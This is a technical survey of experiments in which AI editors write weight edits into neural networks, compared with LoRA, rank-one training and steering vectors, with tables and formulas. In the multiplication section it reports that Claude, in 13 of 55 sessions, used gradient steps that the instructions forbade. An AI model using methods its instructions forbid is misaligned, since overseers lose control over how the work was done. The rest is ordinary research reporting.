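The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. The edit sets g = r = αk and c = v / (α silu(α)), where k is the key, v is the vector to add and α is a constant. If s = k·x measures how well the input matches the key, the unit adds

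s × silu(αs) / silu(α) × v

A full match (s = 1) adds exactly v. With the script's α = 5, a match of 0.1 adds only 0.6 percent of v, whereas a plain rank-one edit to a matrix would add 10 percent. The gate therefore greatly reduces side effects on inputs that match only partly.

The in-context task vector v is the shift that worked examples cause at the prompt's last token. The script averages this shift over the sixteen words, each time using the other fifteen as the examples. It finds k with a regression that separates the last token from all other positions and from ordinary sentences. It then overwrites the unit that normally contributes least, which changes 2,688 weights.

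A simpler version of the script adds v at every token. It is about as accurate as the gated version, at 56.2 percent, but it raises perplexity on ordinary text from 17.3 to 47.1, while the gated version leaves perplexity unchanged. The accuracy on the task therefore comes from v, and the key keeps the edit from affecting other text.

The editors evidently knew the research on task vectors, though nobody had told them about it. In 95 of 138 runs they used the term "task vector" or its synonym "function vector", and in 89 their main strategy was to inject one. Skianis and Likas also checked the weights of 87 finished edits, of which 32 contained gated units of this kind and 17 changed only what existing units write. They could test 47 of these 49 edits in parts, and in 37 the recognizable part alone kept at least 90 percent of the full edit's accuracy.

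### A fixed formula against training

The script did slightly better than the trained rank-one edit on capitals, seven points worse on antonyms, and failed completely on arithmetic. Skianis and Likas didn't isolate the cause of the arithmetic failure, but it may be the way Qwen splits text into tokens. A common word like "death" is typically a single token, so adding v once, at the end of the prompt, can determine the whole answer. A capital's name may take several tokens, but the first usually determines the rest. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, after a separate token for the space, so to double 177 it has to produce a space, then 3, 5 and 4. The key matches only the last token of the prompt, so the unit adds v when the model predicts the space and almost nothing when it predicts the digits.

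This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that adds v at every token also scored below 1 percent on arithmetic. The vector itself is probably part of the problem. The script measures it where the correct next token is a space for every number, so it may contain little information about which digits should follow. French words also often take several tokens, and on translation the version without a key scored 48.4 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for the gated one.

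Training doesn't have this problem because its loss covers every token of the answer. If the model gets the second digit wrong, the next gradient step changes the edit. The script averages over one position, chosen in advance, and uses no information about whether the answer was right, except when someone compares its layers and strengths on the 30 development items.

Skianis and Likas used such comparisons to select both the constructed and the trained edits, but made more of them for the trained edits. For the rank-one edit, they tried five layers and three learning rates and scored the result every ten steps, up to 120 steps, so they chose each trained edit from up to 180 candidates.

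The script also doesn't test the best that a formula can do. The implicit rank-one update adapts the one-token formula for a prompt's effect, but it edits only one layer and leaves out the added vector that the exact version requires. The comparison also left out the more careful methods for writing prompts into weights by Mazzawi and colleagues and by Merzin and colleagues. The evidence shows that one simple formula is not enough for all six tasks, but it doesn't show how well a better one would do.

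### An adaptive editor against training

The editors' results need two corrections. One accounts for unfinished runs, because an editor can run out of turns, while training always finishes. Scoring every run as the editor left it lowers Opus from 90.4 to 80.5 percent, below all the training methods, and Gemini from 93.0 to 87.6. It raises Fable to 89.7, although one of Fable's two unfinished runs had raised perplexity to 873.5. Astra finished all 18 of its runs, so its result doesn't change.

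The other correction concerns the examples that editors typed in themselves, a median of 72 in the runs where they did so. When Skianis and Likas also gave the training methods the typed-in examples that weren't in the test set, LoRA rose from 87.9 to 90.7 percent and the trained rank-one edit from 88.2 to 89.1 percent. They also repeated the experiment and limited the editors to the sixteen examples.

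| Editor | Free to add examples | Only the sixteen | Training on the sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.8 | 85.8 | 86.5 to 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 81.0 | 86.5 to 88.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one choice of examples | 86.1 | 79.5 | 85.5 to 87.5 |

All three now perform worse than training, although Gemini's gap is small enough to be due to chance. Astra had generated some examples with a program instead of typing them in. In one run on adding seven, it had used every number from 0 to 999 and computed the answers in code. Under the rule, its accuracy on that set fell from 100 to 37.5 percent.

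Removing the answers lowered scores much less than restricting the editor did. Gemini received sixteen inputs and a one-sentence description of the task, and wrote the answers itself. The 14 of 18 runs it finished averaged 94 percent. So the editors' apparent efficiency with sixteen examples comes largely from what they learned in their own training by gradient descent. Part of the search behind these edits therefore took place in another network, before the experiment.

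In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that constructed edits beat training more clearly in image recognition. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that edit ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to recognize noisy or low-contrast photographs. Eight training methods used the same 64 degraded and 64 clean images, with the same number of trial evaluations and the same limit on lost accuracy. Each figure below is the gain on degraded images plus the change on clean ones, in percentage points.

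| Type of image | Two programs by Opus | Best of eight training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | +10.5 and +17.6 | +8.7 |
| Low contrast | +8.8 and +14.3 | +3.4 |

In a small vision transformer, one program's edit for noise gained about 32 points. Training only the weights it changed, starting from their original values, gained just 3.6 points, so knowing which weights to change was not enough to find the edit. Full fine-tuning needed 4,096 images of each kind to match the program. But the program again made its own data. Opus inferred the type of noise from the images, and the program added similar noise to clean images to measure its effect. The training methods used only the original noisy images. Training on the same artificial images would show how much of the program's advantage comes from the construction itself.

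### A new wording

The word-task edits differ more in accuracy when the prompts are reworded. Skianis and Likas tested them on a question-and-answer format and on five other formats that none of the editing methods had used.

| Method | Original wording | Question and answer | Five further wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.9 |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 59.6 | 29.8 |
| Trained rank-one edit | 88.2 | 48.1 | 17.1 |
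| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 13.4 | 5 to 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 12.8 | 5 to 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, told of four wordings | 83.8 | 84.7 | 20.9 |

The fall to 13 percent occurs because the gated unit's key responds to the prompt format and hardly at all to the task. In the edits whose effect came from such units, the largest unit had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. The unit therefore does not activate when the format changes, and two such edits in the same model both activate on every prompt. Skianis and Likas added together eleven pairs of working edits, and for nine of the pairs the model scored below 8 percent on one of the two tasks.

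Astra did much better on the question-and-answer wording when its instructions listed that wording as one of the four used for scoring. But it lost about nine points on the original wording, and its median edit grew from about 546,000 weights to 8.7 million. So the narrowness came mostly from what the editors were asked to do, and a key can cover several formats if the editor is told about them in advance.

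The trained edits had also seen only the original wording, but they kept about half or more of their accuracy in the question-and-answer format. Their advantage over the constructed edits was much smaller on the other five wordings, where the trained rank-one edit did slightly worse than Astra's broader edit. Examples in the prompt kept far more of their accuracy, though they had the benefit of being rewritten in each new format. Gradient descent on sixteen examples in one format also doesn't find an edit that works for the task in general.

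### An adaptive editor against a fixed formula

The editors' greatest advantage over the script was that they could abandon a construction that didn't work. On translation, some of them instead copied the embedding of "English" (the vector that represents that word in the model) into that of "Input", and the embedding of "French" into that of "Output". The model then processes the prompt roughly as if it began with "English:" and ended with "French:". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an editor with downloadable weights, reached 83.7 percent this way and left perplexity unchanged, while the scripted task vector reached 37.5 percent.

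Copying two embeddings is among the simplest formulas in this field. A script could do it, but nothing in this script would have selected it. The four main editors used rewriting the format as their main strategy in 23 of their 72 runs. Much of the 30-point gap between the editors and the script therefore reflects the editors' search among formulas, which a researcher normally does before writing a script.

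The gap narrows when a person has already chosen formulas that suit the problem. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space (2026)*, fixed and scripted methods repaired transformers with deliberately introduced faults about as well as a language-model editor did in several conditions. Yao's rule-based program beat a 27-billion-parameter editor on structured faults, but Yao acknowledges that the strongest commercial models might still help with problems the program's repairs don't cover.

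Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, separated the choice of formula from the trials that follow it. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, so that, for example, a prompt for a cat would produce a green cat. Astra wrote a program that computes several directions of change, and a numerical optimizer set the strength of each by testing 24 combinations. The same optimizer tuned a handwritten extension of a published formula. Another model then judged whether each image still showed the subject and matched the new description.

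| Edit | Judged successful | Closer to the new description by an automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten formula | 27.7% | 81.2% |
| Random search among standard formulas | 32.0% | 71.4% |
| Astra's first program | 37.7% | 80.6% |
| Astra's program after revision | 28.0% | 86.8% |

The optimizer used an automatic score, which can rise even when the cat has disappeared from the picture. Astra received such scores, along with sample images, before it revised its program. After the revision and another round of optimization, the automatic score rose but the real gain was lost. Gao and colleagues can't say whether the revised program or the new round of optimization caused the loss. Astra's 10-point lead over the handwritten formula is also an exploratory result. Their preregistered comparison, between revised programs by Claude Opus 5.5 and the handwritten formula, showed no advantage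 for the revised programs.

Once a search has found a formula for one kind of problem, the formula can be reused on other networks without searching again, at least within one architecture. Li and colleagues reran ten of their image-recognition programs on five separately trained copies of the same architecture, with no language model involved. On average, each program kept between 83 and 110 percent of its original gain. Copying the finished weight changes into the other networks produced no gain, because separately trained networks arrange their units differently. The programs measure each network afresh, and in one network a program placed its corrections in blocks 2, 3 and 6 instead of 2, 4 and 6. That program therefore includes a rule for choosing the location, whereas Barry's linear program for the loop repair had to take the location from Astra.

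### How closely the edits resemble known formulas

If an editor's final change is close to what a simple formula would give, the editor's trials may have added little to the direction of the edit. Ropinski and Kranz (2026) measured this for image classifiers in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*. The editors had to move a concept, such as one species of bird, from class y to class t, or correct a recurring mistake. They received statistics on five or eight images that should change class and 64 whose predictions should stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always edited the final matrix W, which turns an image's features into class scores. Its changes were almost exactly rank one and typically involved 2 to 8 percent of the features.

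Let μ₁ be the average feature vector of the images to change and μ₀ that of the others. An activation contrast gives this edit:

W' = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ, where d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

The vector e_t has a 1 in the row for class t and zeros elsewhere, and e_y is defined the same way for class y. The edit raises the score of t and lowers that of y for images whose features point along d. If y leads t by an average of m on the images to change, the smallest β that puts t ahead by an average of 1 is (m + 1) / (2μ₁·d).

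One step of gradient descent gives something very similar. For an image with features f and the new label t, the step is proportional to (e_t − p)fᵀ, where p lists the predicted probabilities. If the classifier is nearly certain that the images belong to y, then p is close to e_y, and the average step is proportional to

(e_t − e_y)μ₁ᵀ

The constructed edit and the gradient step have the same output direction and differ only in the input pattern. Suppose the typical image that should change, μ₁, is (3, 1) and the typical other image, μ₀, is (3, 0). The contrast direction is μ₁ − μ₀ = (0, 1), so the constructed edit doesn't affect μ₀. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises the score of t by 1.0 for μ₁, but also by 0.9 for μ₀. The contrast avoids this unwanted increase by subtracting μ₀, while training would have to correct it in later steps using the other images.

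Opus's edits were closer to the contrast. Their average cosine similarity to it was between 0.72 and 0.93 in eight of nine settings, compared with 0.51 to 0.87 for the gradient step. In the ninth, a confusion between classes in the Entity-30 dataset, the similarities were only 0.38 and 0.40. These figures cover only the entries that Opus changed. Ropinski and Kranz wrote the contrast rule after studying Opus's edits in a pilot, so some resemblance is unsurprising.

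An edit's similarity to the formulas predicted its score in only one setting. Astra scored about as well as Opus with a different kind of edit. In the smaller networks, Astra changed an average of 206 of the 512 features, while Opus usually changed a few dozen at most.

Both editors got most of their final score from their first change, but that change also lowered the classifier's overall accuracy, by about 10 points in Opus's case. Later changes repaired much of the damage, leaving accuracy 3 to 4 points below the original. In a separate test, limiting Opus to a single change lowered its score by 0.10 (a perfect score is 1), which could be due to chance. Allowing twelve changes instead of eight made no detectable difference.

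## Can a constructed edit install a procedure the model lacks?

Qwen could already do the word tasks in the last comparison when given examples in its prompt, and the loop repair let a model finish calculations it could already perform. Both kinds of edit removed an obstacle to using an existing ability. Installing a procedure is harder because the edit has to supply the steps of a calculation that the model doesn't perform under any prompt tried so far. Yang and colleagues compared constructed and trained edits on this problem, using spatial questions and Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model from the loop repair.

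### Two spatial tasks

Each question in the reference-frame task gives an observer's position and heading on a map and the position of a landmark. The model has to answer whether the landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. In one question, the observer stands at (2, 87) facing west and the landmark is at (1, 62). The landmark is 1 unit west and 25 units south, so it lies mainly south, which is to the left of someone facing west. If we number north, east, south and west from 0 to 3, and ahead, right, behind and left in the same way, the rule is

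answer = (direction of the landmark − heading) mod 4

Here 2 − 3 is −1, which equals 3 modulo 4, so the answer is left. The test has 128 such questions.

For the other task, the researchers took 200 questions, 20 at each of ten difficulty levels, from StepGame, a much larger published dataset. Each question gives statements such as "T is north east of W", some of them irrelevant, and the model has to work out where one letter is relative to another. The model has to combine several statements, but it doesn't have to rotate anything because all directions refer to the same map.

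The table gives accuracy in percent. The third and fourth rows use Takehi and colleagues' loop edit, and the fifth and sixth add help to the prompt.

| Condition | Reference frame | StepGame |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| Unedited model | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Loop edit with its entries shuffled | 1.6 | 19.8 |
| Loop edit | 22.1 | 33.7 |
| Loop edit, method described in the prompt | 20.3 | 30.5 |
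| Loop edit, method and two worked examples in the prompt | 7.8 | 32.7 |
| LoRA trained on answers only | 23.7 | 12.2 |
| Rank-one LoRA trained on worked solutions | 100 | 98.8 |

Shuffling the loop edit removes its gain on StepGame too. With the intact edit, the model does clearly better on StepGame than it would by giving the same answer every time, but on the reference-frame task it scores 22.1 percent, slightly worse than a constant answer. The edit let the model finish its answers on that task, where only 3 of 128 reached the token limit, compared with at least 126 before, but it didn't enable the model to convert map directions.

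A further test helps to distinguish skills the model lacks from skills it has but fails to use. Yang and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode, in which the unedited model loops, and told the model to reason step by step in its visible answer. Its score rose from 10 to 96.1 percent on the map-distance questions and from 13 to 89.6 percent on the same questions about products. But it reached only 29.7 percent on the reference-frame task and 25.5 percent on StepGame. The model could evidently already compare distances, but it shows little sign of having the reference-frame procedure.

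### Why further constructed edits failed

Yang and colleagues tried five times to add a second constructed edit to the loop-edited model, and none of the attempts improved on it. GPT-6 Astra's attempt did no better than a random edit of the same size. In another attempt, on StepGame questions that ask for a relation in reverse, the direction the researchers found in the activations reduced the probability of the correct continuation more than a random direction did, so they wrote nothing into the weights.

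A third edit came closer to installing a procedure. It used eight MLP units in layer 20 to store how relative directions map to compass directions for each heading, for example that right means south for someone facing east. When the model continued recorded solutions, its accuracy on such statements for headings other than north rose from 26.7 to 65.3 percent. When it solved problems by itself, its score rose from 7 to 10 out of 32 on reference-frame questions but fell from 17 to 13 out of 40 on StepGame. These results missed thresholds set in advance, and the researchers dropped the edit.

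The final experiment tested whether the model had a signal that an edit could strengthen. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained on the activations in layer 20 at the points where the model states its conclusions. The probe for the answer had four possible answers to choose from and was right 37.6 percent of the time. The reference-frame task also requires comparing the horizontal and vertical offsets to decide which direction dominates. The probe for that comparison was right 53.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

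An activation contrast would subtract the average state for tall offsets from the average state for wide ones. If a linear classifier can barely tell the two groups apart, that difference contains little information about the comparison, and strengthening it would shift both groups in much the same way.

The signal can be missing from the contrast even if the model has all the information it needs. Suppose the layer simply stores the two offsets as coordinates:

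| Group | States | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1), (−5, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Tall | (1, 5), (1, −5), (−1, 5), (−1, −5) | (0, 0) |

The contrast is zero, even though comparing absolute values gives the answer for each state. Taking an absolute value is nonlinear, so an edit would have to add that operation to the network before there was anything to amplify. Editing a later linear layer alone couldn't do this, because of the frozen-span bound. The weak probe result likewise doesn't prove that the model lacks the comparison, since it covers only one kind of classifier, at chosen positions in one layer.

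### What the worked solutions contributed

For the trained edits, Yang and colleagues generated 2,048 new reference-frame scenes, took 5,120 problems from StepGame's training set, and used programs to write a solution to each. A reference-frame solution lists what ahead, right, behind and left mean for the given heading, calculates both offsets, identifies the larger one and converts the resulting direction. The LoRA adapters learned to produce these solutions in the reasoning mode before the answer.

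The rank-one adapter has 676,416 trainable parameters, or 0.09 percent of the model's total. The constructed edits could change up to 0.1 percent of the weights, so a shortage of adjustable parameters doesn't explain their failure. Training didn't need much data either. A rank-16 adapter trained on 448 examples reached 95.8 percent on the reference-frame task and 90.7 percent on StepGame. Training also worked without the loop edit. Another adapter, trained from the original model, reached 93.8 and 97.0 percent on the same two tasks, although the original model ran out of tokens on nearly every reference-frame question.

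To test whether the adapters only taught the model to write short answers that end, the researchers trained an adapter on solutions whose conclusions were all wrong in the same way, for example one step clockwise from the truth. The adapter learned the wrong rule. It got no question right on either task, and its answers matched the wrong labels on all 128 reference-frame questions and 197 of the 200 StepGame questions.

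Gradient descent on the same questions failed when the model could reason as it liked and only the final label counted toward the loss. At its best checkpoint, the adapter solved 27 percent of held-out reference-frame problems and 8 percent of held-out StepGame problems. The worked solutions split the task into steps that each depend on a few words already in the text, and a final label doesn't show those steps. For example, once the model has written that the offsets are 2 and 25, it only has to compare those two numbers.

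The solution programs already contain the procedure, so the people who wrote them deserve part of the credit. But the worked solutions weren't enough on their own. Putting two of them in the prompt made the reference-frame score worse, and most of those outputs ended their reasoning without a usable answer. This also rules out an easy way to construct the edit from a prompt, because no prompt had produced the right behavior to copy.

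### What the trained procedure displaced

The trained adapters almost entirely lost the ability to compare distances. The loop-edited model got 94.0 percent of the map questions and 92.2 percent of the product questions right, while all three adapters that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 0 and 2 percent on both. On every map question, the adapters began a StepGame solution and typically ended with a direction such as "upper-right" instead of the B or C that the question asked for. The rank-16 adapters did the same on questions about prices and weights, although those questions contain no spatial words.

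The model may still have the distance skill, hidden by the new habit. An earlier adapter, trained only on reference-frame problems, answered StepGame questions in the reference-frame format, and training on both tasks fixed that. Adding some distance questions to the training data might fix the new problem too, but the researchers haven't tried it.

They also removed parts of the training data to test how far the procedure extends. The numbers are percent accuracy on test questions from the removed part.

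| Removed from training | Loop edit | Trained without this part | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 of 196 StepGame sentence patterns | 31 | 82 | 95 |
| StepGame levels 6 to 10 | 22 | 42 | 93 |
| Four combinations of heading and answer | 24 | 33 and 50 | 100 |

Neither of the two adapters in the last row did significantly better than the loop edit. The training data included every heading and every answer, but not these four pairings. In one typical error, the model correctly wrote that right is south for an observer facing east, then concluded that a landmark to the south was behind, which would be true for someone facing north. The adapter seems to have memorized pairings of direction and answer instead of learning the formula, which would have covered all sixteen combinations.

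These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each adapter only once. The two methods also had different amounts of data and computing time. Astra's development set contained 72 questions, while the main adapters had 7,168 worked solutions. Yang and colleagues therefore compare what each method achieved, not how efficiently. Their failed edits all started from the model's own activations, not from a full statement of the procedure, and they don't rule out other constructions.

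### Programs that reuse what a network has

In *WeightCode*, Li and colleagues started from rules and demonstrations as well as labeled examples. They count a capability as installed when a network succeeds on inputs it used to fail on and loses almost no accuracy on those it already handled. This definition counts recognizing noisy photographs as a capability, even though the network could already recognize clean ones. Two of their other experiments come closer to installing a procedure. All of their networks are small, with about 0.2 million to 11.7 million weights.

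One transformer translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, and it got none of the longer commands containing "jump" right. A program written by Claude Opus 5.5 took the grammar of the commands as input and raised accuracy on these longer commands to 99.8 percent by changing 257 weights. It moved the vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run", and set the output weights for the matching action. The network could already repeat and combine actions, so the edit only had to supply a new word for it to use.

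The other network controls an agent in a simulated room, and at first the agent could only walk to a named object. From eight demonstrations, the program taught the network to make the agent pick the object up, with 98.4 percent success. The program copied the vectors for "go" and "to" into those for "pick" and "up", so the agent walks to the object as before, and built a detector that triggers the pickup action when the right object is in front. Imitation training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1 percent success if it had to preserve the old skill. Li and colleagues wrote out the program's rule separately, and the rule correctly predicted success or failure in all 2,000 test episodes.

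The programs did worse when the model had less to reuse. One program wrote a new operation into a transformer that already knew eight operations on strings of symbols. The edited model was always right when it applied the new operation alone to short strings, but was right only 6 percent of the time when it combined the new operation with an old one. Fine-tuning on examples generated from the same rule raised that to 100 percent. Another program added five new classes to an image classifier whose features didn't separate them well. The edited classifier recognized 17.2 percent of the new images, while simply storing an average for each class gave 21.7 percent.

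Copying a finished weight change fails between separately trained image networks but works between networks that started from the same pretrained weights. For two programs, copying the change between such networks kept 96 and 87 percent of the gain from rerunning the program. A program can also damage an earlier edit. One for low-contrast images overwrote two units that held a correction for noise, because those units looked unused on clean images. Programs written after inspecting the edited network avoided them.

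### Multiplication without training

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that someone can write a missing procedure into a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B, with 50 runs of the model per session. An ability counts as missing only if accuracy stays within five points of guessing when the model answers directly, when it reasons step by step, and when the prompt explains the algorithm. By this standard, Qwen can't follow a story in which people repeatedly swap objects. It also can't multiply long numbers, even with step-by-step reasoning.

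Claude didn't change the existing weights, except slightly in one of 55 sessions. It added attention heads and MLP units inside the existing layers, so these models grow, unlike those in the other experiments. One module for addition works in four steps:

- A gate recognizes the expected prompt and multiplies the module's output by zero everywhere else.
- New attention heads find the two digits in the current column from their positions.
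- New MLP units work out whether the columns to the right produce a carry.
- The last units raise the score of the digit (a + b + carry) mod 10.

The same steps apply to every column, so the method extends to longer numbers. Claude could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten official sessions produced modules that were right on every test problem up to 30 digits. Their known flaw is that each module checks for carries only within a limited number of columns. In 55,555,555 + 44,444,445, a carry has to pass through seven columns that each add up to 9, which may be enough to make some modules fail. Random test problems rarely contain such a long run of these columns.

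The next table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen. LoRA trained on 25,600 examples, as many as the editor's 50 runs could cover.

| Task | Unedited, best prompt | Written modules | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow three swapped objects | 38.0 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Follow seven swapped objects | 18.4 | 99.2 | 80.9 |
| Work out who is lying | 83.6 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Multiply, at lengths the model lacks | 0.3 | 100 | 1.3 |

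The multiplication test goes up to 20 digits, but training stopped at 6. The LoRA result is a weak baseline because the prompts ask for only the final number. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that worked solutions would have helped. Rivadeneira Quintero also acknowledges that there are better methods for training models to handle longer inputs.

Side effects were much smaller than in the spatial experiment. A version of Qwen with five modules made exactly the same predictions as the original on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, and gave the same answers to 15,845 questions from other tests. Four of the 45 modules tested individually had measurable side effects. The five-module version scored 41.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, compared with 20.0 for the original and 35.0 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. However, the whole gain over the original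 came from six of the 24 tasks.

The gates that limit side effects also restrict the modules to a fixed task format. Most modules still worked when the task was reworded in ways the editor had been told to expect, but one fell to 76.8 percent. The addition module doesn't respond to word problems. Even a perfect calculator for sums and differences would have raised Qwen's score on a set of such problems only from 23.5 to 28.3 percent, because the model also has to work out what to calculate.

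Much of the search took place before the official sessions. For multiplication, swapped objects and the liar puzzles, Claude worked from a manual that recorded the algorithm and the useful trigger positions from earlier development sessions. Claude designed the circuits itself for following directions and evaluating logical expressions, but Qwen could already do those tasks fairly well with step-by-step reasoning. So where Qwen truly lacked the ability, Claude already had a working design.

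The sessions also involved some search. One addition module scored 14 percent on 20-digit numbers in a validation check, and Claude revised it. In 21 of the 55 sessions, Claude tuned some constants numerically, and in 13 of them it used gradient steps on a margin, which the instructions forbade. The procedure itself came from a written algorithm, and none of this tuning used the answers to task examples. The later modules written with algebra alone were just as accurate.

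This approach may have succeeded where the spatial edits failed because Claude only had to find the digits or names in the prompt and then wrote the rest of the calculation, while Yang and colleagues looked for a weak signal to strengthen. The reference-frame task also has an exact formula, so an editor could probably write it into the weights the same way, though nobody has tried. Sycophancy and toxicity have no such formula.

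### Judging whether an ability is blocked or missing

An editor who only has the weights may not know which kind of problem it faces. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, included this judgment in a set of 42 tasks, on networks from about 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. For repairs, they measure capability as the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves, then reduce the score for damage elsewhere:

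score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × compute)

Edit size and compute are measured as fractions of the permitted budget. An edit that achieves half the possible gain but loses 10 points on another test scores about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, before the two smaller penalties. The benchmark strictly limits how often an editor can run the network, so trial and error helps less than in most of the experiments above.

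The two strongest editors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did well at writing small networks from scratch, such as controllers for simple games, scoring 0.83 and 0.86 respectively. Opus scored 0.40 on repairing networks, including several language models. Some runs scored zero because an automatic check flagged them and nobody had reviewed them yet, so the true scores may be higher.

Five tasks mix blocked abilities with missing ones, and the editor should decline to edit when the ability is missing. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* also suggests that editors have trouble adding to what a pretrained model knows. In 87 runs, language models edited pretrained networks to answer science questions. They changed less than 1 percent of the weights in 48 runs,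 and accuracy stayed within one point of the original in 43 of those. In 29 other runs, they replaced the network's contents with facts or rules of their own. The models they wrote from scratch for these questions could recall a stated fact but couldn't chain several together.

Running the model distinguishes the two cases more reliably, as the test with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off showed for distances and reference frames. Marasini and colleagues treat any edit that needs knowledge the model never had as infeasible. That may be right under their tight limits on edit size, since even the addition modules use 11 to 82 million new entries. The multiplication results show that, without such limits, an editor can add a missing procedure if someone can state it exactly.

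## What does training find that an averaged direction misses?

Trained weight changes and constructed edits usually differ in form as well as in how they are produced. To isolate what training contributes, researchers can restrict both methods to a steering vector at one layer. The constructed vector is the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, while gradient descent finds the trained vector. Adding either vector to the layer's output as a bias makes the change permanent.

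### The same form, found in different ways

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. A concept can be as narrow as the Golden Gate Bridge. They found a vector for each concept from 144 responses to instructions. Half of the responses express the concept. A language model then rated the steered model's answers to new instructions on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. They tried each vector at 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five others.

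In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) later trained more vectors for the same concepts at the same layers, with about the same amount of data. The table averages the scores over the four layers.

| How the vector is found | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Difference between averages, no training | 0.239 |
| Training a classifier to detect the concept | 0.098 |
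| Training on preferences, BiPO | 0.192 |
| Training on the wanted text and on detection, ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Training on the wanted text | 0.650 |
| Training on preferences, RePS | 0.720 |

The best trained vector scores three times as high as the averaged one. But two trained vectors score lower than the averaged one, so gradient descent helps only with a suitable loss.

The classifier's vector and the averaged vector are the two best at detecting concepts, scoring 0.940 and 0.942 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but both are much worse at producing them. To see why, suppose that texts with a concept differ from other texts by (4, 1) on average, and that only the second coordinate affects what the model writes. The vector (4, 1) is excellent for detection because the first coordinate separates the texts well. But raising the second coordinate by 2 with this vector requires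 adding (8, 2), which also pushes the first coordinate far from its usual values. Training on the wanted text can find (0, 2), because the training loss depends on what the model writes.

BiPO, short for bi-directional preference optimization, comes from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). Its starting point was the observation that averaged vectors may not match the behavior they are meant to produce. Let y₊ be a response with the behavior, y₋ one without it, p the original model's probability and p_v the probability after adding v. BiPO defines

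Δ(v) = log(p_v(y₊) / p(y₊)) − log(p_v(y₋) / p(y₋))

and minimizes

−log σ(dβΔ(dv))

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and d is randomly 1 or −1. With d = 1, this is DPO's loss applied to a vector instead of the weights. With d = −1, the software subtracts the vector, and the loss rewards the opposite preference.

Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the comparison with p is the problem. The original model would almost never mention a bridge when asked about programming, and BiPO's loss encourages the steered model to stay close to the original. Their own loss, RePS, leaves out the division by p, averages log probabilities over the tokens of each response, and gives the wanted response extra weight if it is improbable under the original model.

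With the RePS loss, rank-4 LoRA in four layers averaged 0.714, no better than the single vector. So a vector is enough for these concepts, at least compared with LoRA. An instruction in the prompt still scored higher than any of these methods, at 0.894.

### Strength, data and layers

A poor choice of strength can make a good direction look useless. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes another AxBench result, the weak performance of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn many directions without labels. It selects a strength for each direction from 20 values and argues that sparse autoencoders can then outperform simple baselines.

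The strength at which a vector is applied during training also matters. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained another kind of vector on the wanted text at a fixed strength, and it scored only 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the same kind of loss but varied the strength at random, which they found made training much more stable. Their vectors averaged 0.650.

Averaged vectors still fall short when their strength is tuned, though. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared a trained edit with three kinds of constructed vector on nine behaviors in 18 models: the difference between averages, the main direction among the individual differences, and the in-context task vector. They added each constructed vector at its best layer or at every layer, and used 200 held-out instructions to choose its strength from five values. The trained edit was one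 vector per layer, found by 200 steps of gradient descent on 400 instructions. A score of 1 means full success.

| Behavior | Trained vectors | Best constructed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Apply a letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Use an arbitrary lookup table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
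| Average of all nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The comparison gives the constructed vectors an advantage, because Gröger and colleagues picked the best variant by its score on the test instructions. Averaging does work for bullet points.

They also repeated the AxBench test on the smaller Gemma model, under a slightly different protocol. The trained vectors scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914. The difference between averages, added at every layer, scored 0.207 at its best strength and 0.017 at twice that strength, where the text became incoherent. Answers produced with the trained vectors were less relevant to the instruction, rated 1.49 compared with 1.73 for the averaged vectors, but they were rated 0.97 for the concept itself, compared with only 0.26 for the averaged vectors.

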